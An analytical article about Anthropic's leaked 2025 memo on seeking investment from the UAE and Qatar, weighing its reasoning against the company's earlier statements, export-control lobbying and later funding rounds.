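# Anthropic's 2025 memo on taking investment from Gulf states

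## Anthropic, the Gulf funds and the leak of July 2025

On 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic, told staff in a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. The magazine WIRED obtained the message, which the press soon called a leaked memo, and published parts of it. Amodei accepted in the memo that the money would enrich "dictators". A year earlier he had argued in print that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

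Qatar's state investment fund bought into Anthropic about six weeks after the memo. MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi's government, helped lead a larger funding round in February 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX's paper gain was about $20 billion when Anthropic listed on the stock market that November.

In *So Much for Ethical AI*, Tangermann saw the memo as the start of a new chapter for Anthropic, "ethics be damned". Amodei held that the company could take the money without giving the investors any say over what it builds. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what sort of company Anthropic is, who controls the Gulf funds, and what Anthropic's rivals had already agreed with those funds by the summer of 2025.

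### The company and its costs

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. They included Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. The company's main product is Claude, a series of large language models, which are AI systems that can answer questions and write text and code. In July 2025 Anthropic was still a private company, with Amazon and Google among its shareholders.

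Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose in its charter. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, published the wording of that purpose from Anthropic's incorporation papers. The 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions commit the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". This purpose is so broad that it leaves the choice of investors to the directors, so the charter could not settle the argument over Gulf money.

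Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety, and the company has since presented itself as the developer that puts safety first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards it requires of itself as its models become more capable. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. On paper, an outside investor can therefore own a large block of shares without controlling the company.

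Work on frontier models, the most capable of the day, is very expensive because it requires many thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, puts the cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at between $10 billion and $20 billion, or more. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion between them in 2026, more than four times their 2023 total, and even they have had to borrow heavily.

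Those four have large profits from other businesses, but Anthropic had none, and its revenue in 2024 was $386 million, less than a twentieth of the price of that single gigawatt. A developer in this position can rent computing power instead of building it, but it still needs money for the rent. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), and one of its investors described "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, it, OpenAI and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX had all lost more money than they had made, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). Companies like these depend on selling shares, and they now need more money than most investors can supply.

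### Who owns the Gulf funds

For decades, the Gulf monarchies have put their surplus oil and gas revenue into sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Alexander cites an estimate that these funds manage over $5 trillion, and reports that $313 billion of capital, equal to 13% of the region's economic output, left the Gulf in 2024. Most other governments are in debt and have little to offer AI companies on that scale.

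The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) gives the fund's size as $524 billion. Mohammed Al-Sowaidi was the QIA's chief executive at the time of the memo.

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, has several such funds. One is Mubadala, which Khaldoon Al Mubarak ran in 2025. MGX is younger and more specialised. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, specifically to invest in AI, and the firm now aims to manage more than $100 billion.

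Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed an AI company called G42 in 2018. G42 built language models and invested in data centres until, in Alexander's account, AI required more capital than a private company could raise. G42 then joined with Mubadala to create MGX, which began work in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX and is also the UAE's national security adviser, so it is hard to separate the investor's interests from the government's. This complicates any attempt to keep an MGX stake purely financial, with a return on the money but no say over the company or its technology.

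Saudi Arabia's equivalent is the Public Investment Fund, chaired by the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. In May 2025 the fund launched its own AI company, HUMAIN. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024, and Amodei's announcement to staff concerned the UAE and Qatar rather than Saudi Arabia.

Critics call these states authoritarian, and few dispute the description. Hereditary rulers govern both the UAE and Qatar, and neither country allows political parties. A November 2024 referendum in Qatar ended elections to the national advisory council, whose members the emir now appoints. Tangermann calls the UAE royal family's human rights record "abysmal" and mentions the detention of prisoners of conscience and the torture of immigrant workers. The article is hostile and makes these charges in passing, without describing any cases.

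Alexander views the Gulf governments much more favourably but still calls them "highly centralized monarchies" that depend on the judgement of a few officials and royals. Alexander considers this mainly an advantage in AI, because a ruler who sees the value of a technology can commit money to it quickly, though the same concentration of power can also lead to wasted capital and sudden policy reversals. For an AI company, this means the same small circle can decide to invest and later ask for something in return. Amodei himself used the words "dictators" and "authoritarian governments", so the dispute is over whether to take their money.

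### The contest for Gulf money in early 2025

By the time of the memo, Anthropic's competitors had been making deals with the Gulf for months. Some deals brought Gulf money to American companies and building sites, while others sent American chips to the Gulf. Amodei objected far more strongly to the chip exports than to the investment.

In December 2024 QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI and the software company Oracle unveiled Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. MGX co-founded Stargate and, according to Alexander, pledged tens of billions of dollars towards American data centres.

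Others in the Emirates were spending on the same scale. Damac, a Dubai property developer with long-standing ties to the Trump Organization, committed at least $20 billion to American data centres. Its chairman, Hussain Sajwani, already had a private holding in Anthropic, which he had bought for $50 million in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. In March 2025 another Abu Dhabi state fund, ADQ, formed a partnership through which it planned to invest up to $12.5 billion in power supplies for American data centres.

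In May President Trump toured the Gulf. Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, joined him, as did other technology investors, according to Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025). WIRED noted that Anthropic's leaders were absent. Their absence fits the pattern of the deals, but it is weak evidence, because we don't know whether Anthropic stayed away or the White House left it out.

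The largest of these, announced during the visit itself, was a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, on a site of about ten square miles. At the end of 2024, the whole Gulf had only around one gigawatt of data-centre capacity installed or under construction, most of it for ordinary cloud computing. At the prices that Alexander quotes, five gigawatts would cost at least $50 billion. G42 and American partners, including the Stargate consortium, are to lead the development. The consortium's share, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt centre, with the first 200 megawatts scheduled for 2026. This was OpenAI's Abu Dhabi data centre, and it gave OpenAI a physical presence in the UAE as well as Emirati backing in the United States.

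Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN also announced that it was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, and made deals with the chip designer AMD and with Amazon's cloud business.

By July 2025, OpenAI had Abu Dhabi's support on two continents and Qatar was a shareholder in xAI. Anthropic had made no comparable deal. A UAE investment firm had bought some of its shares in 2024, but the seller was FTX, so Anthropic received none of the money.

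### The leak

In a message to staff on a Sunday, Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and would try to keep it "purely financial". *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) gives the date as 20 July. WIRED's report appeared soon after, and other outlets were repeating it by 23 July.

The headlines were critical. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* is typical, and Kurko's headline used the phrase "ethical reversal". Amodei had warned staff in the memo of a "comms headache".

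Amodei wrote the leaked memo to colleagues, so it is better evidence than a press release of how he explained the decision inside the company. Its value as evidence is still limited, because he was trying to persuade his staff, and a chief executive who writes to that many people knows that a message can leak.

The public knows the memo only through the passages WIRED quoted. Later articles drew on the same passages, so a dozen reports of the memo rest on one source, and some of them added mistakes. Kurko, for instance, reported that a UAE firm bought Anthropic's 8% stake in FTX, when in fact FTX had owned part of Anthropic.

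### Timeline

The valuations here are post-money, which means that they include the money raised in the round.

- 2024: FTX sells its shares in Anthropic. The buyers include a UAE investment firm and Hussain Sajwani. Anthropic declines investment from Saudi Arabia.
- December 2024: QIA and other Gulf investors buy into xAI.
- January 2025: OpenAI and Oracle unveil Stargate, with MGX as a co-founder.
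- May 2025: Trump tours the Gulf with technology executives. Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus becomes public. Saudi Arabia launches HUMAIN.
- 20 July 2025: Amodei sends the memo. WIRED's report follows within days.
- September 2025: Anthropic names QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round at a valuation of $183 billion.
- 12 February 2026: Anthropic announces a $30 billion round at $380 billion. MGX, by then already a shareholder, is a co-leader.
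- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel go to war with Iran, which retaliates against targets that include American-operated data centres in the Gulf.
- 28 May 2026: Anthropic's valuation reaches $965 billion with a $65 billion round. MGX takes part, as The National (2026) reported, and so does QIA, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft of the papers for a stock market listing.
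- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files the papers publicly.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They close at $97.17, the price behind MGX's $20 billion gain.

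## What Anthropic had said and done about Gulf money before the memo

Before July 2025, Anthropic had turned away Saudi buyers and lobbied over chips and data centres in the Gulf, and its chief executive had argued that democracies should lead in AI. Kurko called the memo a "reversal", which implies that Anthropic had a rule about Gulf money and dropped it, but it is far from clear that the company's earlier words and actions amounted to a rule against taking an authoritarian government's money. The nearest thing to a test came in 2024, when another company put a large block of Anthropic's shares up for sale.

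### The FTX shares

FTX bought its Anthropic shares in 2021 for $500 million. After the exchange collapsed, its bankruptcy estate set out to sell them to repay customers. By March 2024 the AI boom had raised the value of the stake, about 8% of Anthropic, to more than $1 billion. The investment bank Perella Weinberg managed the sale, and several sovereign wealth funds showed interest, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.

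On 22 March CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. The only public account of the motive comes from one of these sources, who, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*, said that Anthropic's executives had cited national security.

Anthropic's founders had the right to reject potential investors, although the company was not the seller and bankers found the buyers. The founders took no part in the fundraising itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. It isn't clear how far their veto went, or whether they had to give reasons for using it.

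That same month FTX agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. According to court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, the largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company, which took 16.6 million shares for $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million for $100 million. Both paid about $30 a share. EnterpriseAM's *Damac ramps up AI investments* attributes the $500 million purchase to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that co-founded MGX.

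Abu Dhabi's government therefore bought more than half of the shares in that sale. If FTX held 8% of Anthropic, ATIC bought about 3% of the company, for as much as FTX had paid for its entire stake three years earlier. The founders had reportedly just used their veto against Saudi Arabia, but they let Abu Dhabi become a sizeable shareholder. Perhaps they considered the UAE less of a security risk, or perhaps their veto was weaker in practice than it sounds. Either way, the sale offers little evidence of a general objection to authoritarian shareholders.

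Turning the Saudis away also cost Anthropic no money, because the proceeds went to FTX's customers. Any loss from having fewer bidders would have fallen on the people FTX owed. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when its own funding was at stake.

Oladimeji wrote in July 2025 that Anthropic had "previously accepted money" from entities associated with Gulf states. If this refers to the FTX sale, it is wrong, because Anthropic gained new shareholders in that sale but received no money.

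The same applies to Damac, whose $50 million stake also came from FTX. DAMAC Group (2024) announced the purchase on 8 July, but EnterpriseAM reports that the group's family office, which manages the owner's private wealth, bought the stake earlier in 2024. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Damac negotiated with Anthropic, and Damac used it to boast of investments in two of Anthropic's competitors, xAI and the French company Mistral. Damac is also a private business, and its stake was a tenth the size of ATIC's, so the purchase is little evidence of Anthropic's attitude to governments.

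### Amodei on democracies and AI

Critics of the memo most often quoted *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024. It is mostly about the good AI could do in areas such as medicine and economic development. The passage on democracies is in a part about peace and government, where Amodei asked whether powerful AI would favour free societies and concluded that nobody could count on it.

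He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate" and that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. He argued that democracies needed this control to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

Amodei called his strategy for this an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, develop the technology quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy. The idea had critics well before the Gulf question came up. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called it fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

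The entente was a plan for governments. Amodei did not discuss in the essay who may own shares in an AI company, and he had not applied the plan to a company's fundraising. A reader who does apply it that way can object to the memo. Countries outside the entente were supposed to gain from AI by supporting the democracies' aims, and nothing in the passages that WIRED quoted suggests that Anthropic asked the UAE or Qatar for any political change in return for shares.

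### Chips and data centres

Anthropic was much more specific about hardware. Amodei's early arguments for export controls concerned China. In January 2025, in an essay excerpted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, he defended the controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models in some respects. Soon afterwards, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he called the controls "quite essential". He reasoned that the cost of building a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, but that more chips always produce a better model at any point in that decline. He concluded that falling costs make it more important to keep an adversary from buying chips on the largest scale.

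In a submission to the White House science office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) warned that some "authoritarian regimes" were courting American AI companies with promises of plentiful, cheap energy. It said companies would risk theft and "disruption or coercion by foreign powers" if they moved model development to such countries or stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) there. The text names no country, but the footnote cites two articles about data centres in the Middle East.

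In the same submission, Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. The Abu Dhabi campus, which became public two months later, was planned to have five gigawatts of capacity, enough by that estimate to train a frontier model.

Anthropic's second intervention concerned the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule put countries into three tiers, with few limits on chip exports to close allies, caps for most other countries and strict controls on adversaries. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, Anthropic backed the rule and asked for parts of it to be tightened. Countries in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic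 wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could split their orders to stay under it.

Anthropic proposed that a country at high risk of chip smuggling should sign an agreement with the American government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, but it did not ask for a ban on data centres in such countries. Under the agreement, the country would have to align its export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of the comment, suggested that middle-tier countries with robust data-centre security should be able to obtain more chips through such agreements.

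Most of these conditions concern China, and a Gulf monarchy could have met all of them while remaining as authoritarian as before. In March, Anthropic also warned about coercion by the host government, but it did not pair that warning with a demand for political reform.

The April comment, submitted less than three months before the memo, also discussed foreign investment. Anthropic argued that there were not enough chips and electrical equipment to build at full scale both in America and abroad. If Washington capped exports, foreign governments with AI ambitions could get large amounts of advanced computing power only by investing in American infrastructure and complying with American controls. Anthropic presented this investment as a benefit of the rule it was recommending.

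In May the Trump administration was instead reportedly considering exporting more than a million advanced chips to the UAE, and it was unclear what restrictions would apply to their use, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). Just Security's *What comes next after Trump's AI deals in the Gulf* gives a reported cap of 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the Abu Dhabi campus. That cap is ten times the number at which Anthropic had wanted a formal agreement. Within two years, G42's share alone would have matched the 200,000 chips in Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster.

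We don't know how hard Anthropic fought the deal. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Ben Buchanan, an adviser to the company and one of the main architects of the Diffusion Rule, had opposed the deal. The report relies on one unnamed person, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether Buchanan was acting for the company. White House officials were annoyed with Anthropic anyway, partly because it had separately lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

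In public the company was more even-handed. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said at a conference in May that "you want to have data centers stood up in many different countries", on American chips. He then compared those data centres to "factories that can turn out both cars and tanks" and said that those in countries without long-standing ties to the United States would need a very close look. His call for safeguards was milder than the March submission. In the memo, Amodei counted the outcome as a defeat, writing of "having failed to prevent that dynamic at the collective level". Days after he sent it, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still called strict export controls a crucial next step.

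### Three principles that Anthropic might have broken

A critic could have at least three rules in mind: that Anthropic takes no Saudi money, that the AI supply chain must stay out of authoritarian hands, and that Anthropic does nothing to enrich authoritarian rulers. They are easy to confuse because they all concern the same few governments.

The rule against Saudi money is the narrowest. The public learned of it from CNBC, which cited anonymous sources, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced it or said how long it would last. The company's conduct in 2024 was consistent with the rule, and the memo does not break it, since Amodei proposed to approach the UAE and Qatar. If the objection to Saudi Arabia was national security, it is unclear why Abu Dhabi's money did not raise the same concern, particularly when the chairman of MGX is the UAE's national security adviser. But Anthropic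 had already made this distinction between Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi in the FTX sale, sixteen months before the memo.

Anthropic had publicly stated a principle about the supply chain, repeatedly and in detail. Its position was less absolute than the slogan, because it would have allowed large data centres in countries that accepted American conditions. The company's behaviour was consistent with this position. It had no Gulf data centre while OpenAI was planning one, and it defended the Diffusion Rule to an administration that was about to rescind it.

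Taking Gulf investment does not by itself break this principle. The American Bazaar reported that Amodei told staff Anthropic would not build data centres in the region, and the memo separates capital from control of the supply chain. The April comment already relies on that distinction, so Amodei did not invent it in July to excuse the decision. The April comment was about investment in infrastructure on American soil, where a foreign fund might own part of a building and its equipment. The one real gap is that Anthropic had not discussed foreign funds owning part of a company that makes frontier models, as a shareholder in Anthropic does. Such a shareholder would undermine the principle if it could use its money to obtain chips, data centres or a say over the technology.

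There is no evidence that Anthropic had ever adopted a rule against enriching authoritarian rulers, though the memo plainly breaks such a rule, as Amodei admitted. He called the benefit to "dictators" a "real downside" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. In early 2025, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations asked him for specific proof that the company's mission was more than marketing. Amodei gave four examples, none of which concerned investors: Anthropic's research into the inner workings of AI models, its method of training them on written principles, its delay of the first Claude and its Responsible Scaling Policy. He added that "our commitments have held up pretty well".

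Anthropic had not acted as though it had such a rule, either. Its founders allowed ATIC's purchase, which gave Abu Dhabi's government a direct interest in Anthropic's success. In his remark, Amodei seems to be answering an objection he expected from his staff, some of whom may well have believed that the company had this rule. Employees can reasonably feel let down when their employer doesn't meet a standard it never wrote down, and a company that presents itself as unusually principled encourages them to assume it has such standards. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it is different from saying that the company broke a promise.

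### What the press meant by a reversal

Kurko's article refers to Anthropic's "past opposition to funding from authoritarian regimes". The American Bazaar similarly reported that Anthropic "had avoided funding from authoritarian governments earlier", giving the Saudi exclusion as its example. These accounts turn the refusal of one country, on national security grounds, into a policy towards authoritarian governments in general. In the same week, Oladimeji made the opposite claim, that Anthropic had taken Gulf-linked money before. The 2024 share sale can seem to support either account, because Anthropic turned away Saudi Arabia but a Gulf-linked buyer did get in.

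The Decoder used a better standard. It compared the memo with the sentence about democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* and called the change a "shift". Oladimeji quoted the same sentence and wrote that the memo "chafes against" it, which seems about right. If setting the terms means control over chips, models and the rules for their use, Amodei could sell shares to Qatar and still hold his old view. But his view had changed a great deal in nine months if it also means that authoritarian governments should not gain wealth and standing from the most important AI companies. The essay's wording allows both readings, but the strategy Amodei built on it emphasises supply chains and chips, which favours the narrower one.

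Anthropic's practice did change, as it had never before sought to raise money for itself from Gulf governments. In September 2025, Bloomberg described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". "Ignored" fits the record better than "opposed", although the company had considered and rejected Saudi money in 2024.

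## What the memo says, step by step

In the memo, Amodei gave his reasons for asking Gulf governments for money. He wrote informally, under headings such as "Erosion of Standards" and "Comms Headaches". WIRED published excerpts in July 2025. Put in order, his reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The Middle East has at least $100 billion of capital. (A factual claim.)
2. Without some of that money, Anthropic will find it much harder to stay at the frontier. (A forecast.)
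3. The investment will probably enrich dictators, but this is a cost to accept and not a reason to refuse. (A forecast, then a value judgement.)
4. The grave danger is authoritarian control of the AI supply chain, and a purely financial stake does not bring that control. (A forecast, then a factual claim about what shareholders get.)
5. The investors may gain some soft power, but Anthropic will refuse any conditions they ask for. (A forecast, then a promise.)
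6. Anthropic tried to stop the whole industry from courting the Gulf and failed, so it is now at a disadvantage if it alone stays out. (Two factual claims.)
7. Critics will call the decision hypocritical, and they will be wrong. (A forecast, then a value judgement.)

Conclusion: Anthropic should seek a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" from the UAE and Qatar. (A value judgement. Amodei wrote that the decision had downsides but was "the right one overall".)

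The memo's argument depends on its forecast about the frontier, because the money has to bring a large benefit to outweigh the drawbacks that Amodei himself listed. The argument doesn't need the reply to critics.

### The money and the frontier

Amodei put the region's capital at "easily $100B or more". If anything, this is too low, since QIA alone managed more than five times as much. But Anthropic could hope to raise only a fraction of the region's capital. By July 2025 the company had raised nearly $20 billion in total, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025).

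He then wrote that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had turned the money down. The best available evidence would be the Gulf's share of what the company later raised, and whether other investors would have supplied the same sum on similar terms.

Amodei sounded more confident in public. In a podcast interview that premiered ten days after the memo, he discussed whether a company with $20 billion could compete with one with $100 billion. "My answer is basically yes, because of the talent density," he said, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He also expected Anthropic's data centres to be roughly as large as its rivals'.

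He could consistently believe both, since a company can compete with less money and still find it harder. But he had a motive for making each statement. In the memo he was asking staff to accept unpleasant investors, and on the podcast he was telling the public, including future investors, that Anthropic was a good bet. So neither statement is strong evidence of whether the company needed the money.

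### Dictators and hardware

Amodei's forecast that dictators would profit has come true, at least on paper, with MGX's $20 billion gain. He wasn't exaggerating by calling them dictators. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) cites the US State Department's 2024 human rights report, which mentions credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention in the UAE, and the research group Freedom House, which scores the country 18 out of 100 for freedom.

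No evidence can settle whether Amodei was right to reject the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success. But that rule is very easy to reject, because any company with a great many customers will benefit some bad people. A narrower rule, such as selling no new shares to governments that jail their critics, would be practical. Anthropic grew quickly before 2025 without, as far as anyone knows, selling new shares to a Gulf government. Amodei would have to object that the narrower rule costs Anthropic too much money, so his case would again depend on whether the company needs that money to stay at the frontier.

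He was willing to lose employees over some principles. The same summer, by his own account in The Singju Post's transcript, he told staff in another Slack message that Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match offers from Meta, because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues.

Amodei put much more weight on the difference between money and hardware. He considered it dangerous to give authoritarian governments the AI supply chain, because they could use AI "to gain military dominance or to gain leverage over democratic countries". His examples were large data centres in the Middle East and the sale to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In the week of the memo, Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that the Trump administration had just reversed its controls on the H20, and that Ben Buchanan, the Anthropic adviser who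 had opposed the Abu Dhabi deal, said the sales threatened "American dominance in AI".

Whether a stake is purely financial depends on the votes, board seats and access to information that come with it. Anthropic had already sold a large non-voting stake to FTX, whose $500 million originally bought 13.56% of the company, according to Big Technology. Amodei also gave FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, no seat on the board, and recalled thinking that he sounded like "a bad person to deal with every day". But FTX is a poor guide to the Gulf funds, because it collapsed before Anthropic's largest funding rounds and never had billions more to offer or withhold.

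An obvious objection is that profits from Anthropic could in principle help to pay for the computing power that Amodei wanted to keep from governments like the UAE's. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of MGX, also chairs G42, a developer of the Abu Dhabi campus. The Intercept describes research that tied G42 to ToTok, a messaging app through which the Emirati government spied on its users.

Amodei could answer that Abu Dhabi has never been short of money, but that it lacked permission to buy American chips, which shares in Anthropic do not provide. This answer is fairly good, but it holds only while the US restricts chip sales, and by the date of the memo the US was relaxing those restrictions.

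### Soft power

Amodei wrote that, after the first investment, "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give the funds "some soft power", which would make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future".

An investor can influence a company without voting or making threats. A company that raises money every few months wants its existing shareholders to invest again, and it knows what would please them. The more it depends on the next round, the more their wishes count. Share terms can't prevent this, even if they give the investor only financial rights.

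He also worried that Anthropic would struggle to raise as much as possible unless it granted some of the investors' other wishes. He proposed that Anthropic see how much it could raise without conditions, which he guessed would still be "many billions", and "then hold firm if they ask".

Amodei began with a figure of $100 billion or more, but he planned to take only the part that came without conditions. The benefit to weigh against the concerns about dictators and soft power is therefore this smaller amount, and he had only a guess at its size.

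His guess looked high at first. In mid-August, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected to raise between $3 billion and $5 billion in total, with QIA among the investors in talks. A round of that size had little room for many billions from the Gulf. Anthropic eventually raised $13 billion, which left more room. A proper test would compare his guess with what QIA and MGX paid in over several rounds.

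The promise to hold firm is harder to check. Amodei did not define "these things" in the passages that WIRED published. Judging by the rest of the memo, he probably meant data centres or a role in the supply chain, but the phrase could also cover board seats or early access to models. Investors also make such requests in private, so a refusal might never become public, though outsiders would probably find out if Anthropic agreed to something as visible as a data centre.

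The repeated fundraising that worried Amodei began barely a month after the $13 billion round. In October 2025, he met MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, and others from the firm to discuss more capital, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025).

### The failed attempt to stop everyone

Under "Erosion of Standards", Amodei explained why Anthropic was seeking Gulf money after lobbying against large data centres there. He described "a race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage "by getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". Anthropic had wanted the American government to restrain all the companies at once. That hope largely ended in May 2025, when Trump rescinded the Diffusion Rule on the day he landed in Riyadh, as Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts.

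In this part of the memo, Amodei meant that Anthropic had failed to prevent the race. His sentence about the failure ends "we're now stuck with it as an individual company", and the "we" is Anthropic. Tangermann instead read the passage as an accusation that the United States had failed to prevent the race.

The factual part of this premise is sound, because OpenAI and others had by then made large deals in the Gulf. Amodei's claim that Anthropic would be at a "significant disadvantage" is less certain, and it raises the same question as his forecast about the frontier. The deals also don't settle the ethical question of whether a failed campaign against a practice justifies joining in.

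Amodei wanted to recover some of the lost ground "while remaining less objectionable", as Kurko quoted him. This standard is weak because it depends on what other companies do. If OpenAI trains its largest models in Abu Dhabi, Anthropic can do a great deal in the Gulf and still be less objectionable than OpenAI.

On the podcast, Amodei described a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and other companies copy it. His main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy. On Gulf money, however, Anthropic was adjusting to a standard its rivals had set.

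### The expected charge of hypocrisy

Under "Comms Headaches", Amodei predicted that outsiders would accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. He wrote that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid", and so understood the issues poorly. He argued that a company can consistently support a rule that binds everyone and then, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what everyone else is doing.

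Amodei's prediction came true within days. Mistakes in some of the coverage gave him a little support, such as Kurko's confusion over the FTX shares. But The Intercept accepted that MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, and still objected. It complained that Anthropic had published a policy paper in May 2026 about keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments without mentioning that one of those governments owned part of the company.

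Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet that this ownership made Anthropic's arguments look "more based on a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". Amodei's defence does not address Tokson's doubt about the company's motives, because a company can hold two consistent positions and be insincere about both.

### Selling Claude in the region

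Amodei added that Anthropic wanted to serve the Gulf "commercially". He called this a "pure positive" that could improve health and help economic development, as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. The argument for the investment doesn't depend on this plan, which would make the Gulf states customers as well as shareholders.

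"Pure positive" is a value judgement that depends on a forecast of who the customers will be. It is easy to accept for a hospital in Doha and much harder to accept for a security agency in a country that Tokson places "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". Testing it would require knowing which Gulf organisations use Claude, what they use it for, and whether Anthropic has ever cut one off. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX have set up access to Claude for their staff, but the records don't show how either company uses it.

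The soft-power problem also arises here, in a form Amodei does not seem to have considered. If a government agency misused Claude, Anthropic would have to discipline a customer whose government might also be a shareholder, perhaps just before the next funding round.

### What Amodei promised

The memo contains five undertakings that later events can test, some firmer than others.

1. Anthropic will take only narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries.
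2. It will not agree to other conditions in return for money, and will hold firm if investors ask.
3. It will not build data centres in the region.
4. It will enforce its acceptable use policy on customers there.
5. It will remain less objectionable than its competitors.

The American Bazaar presented the statements on data centres and the use policy as plain commitments. Amodei described them more loosely, as the conditions under which sales to the region would be a good thing. He also referred to building data centres in the Gulf, so the company could still rent computing power in someone else's, although his reason for keeping hardware out of authoritarian hands would count against that too.

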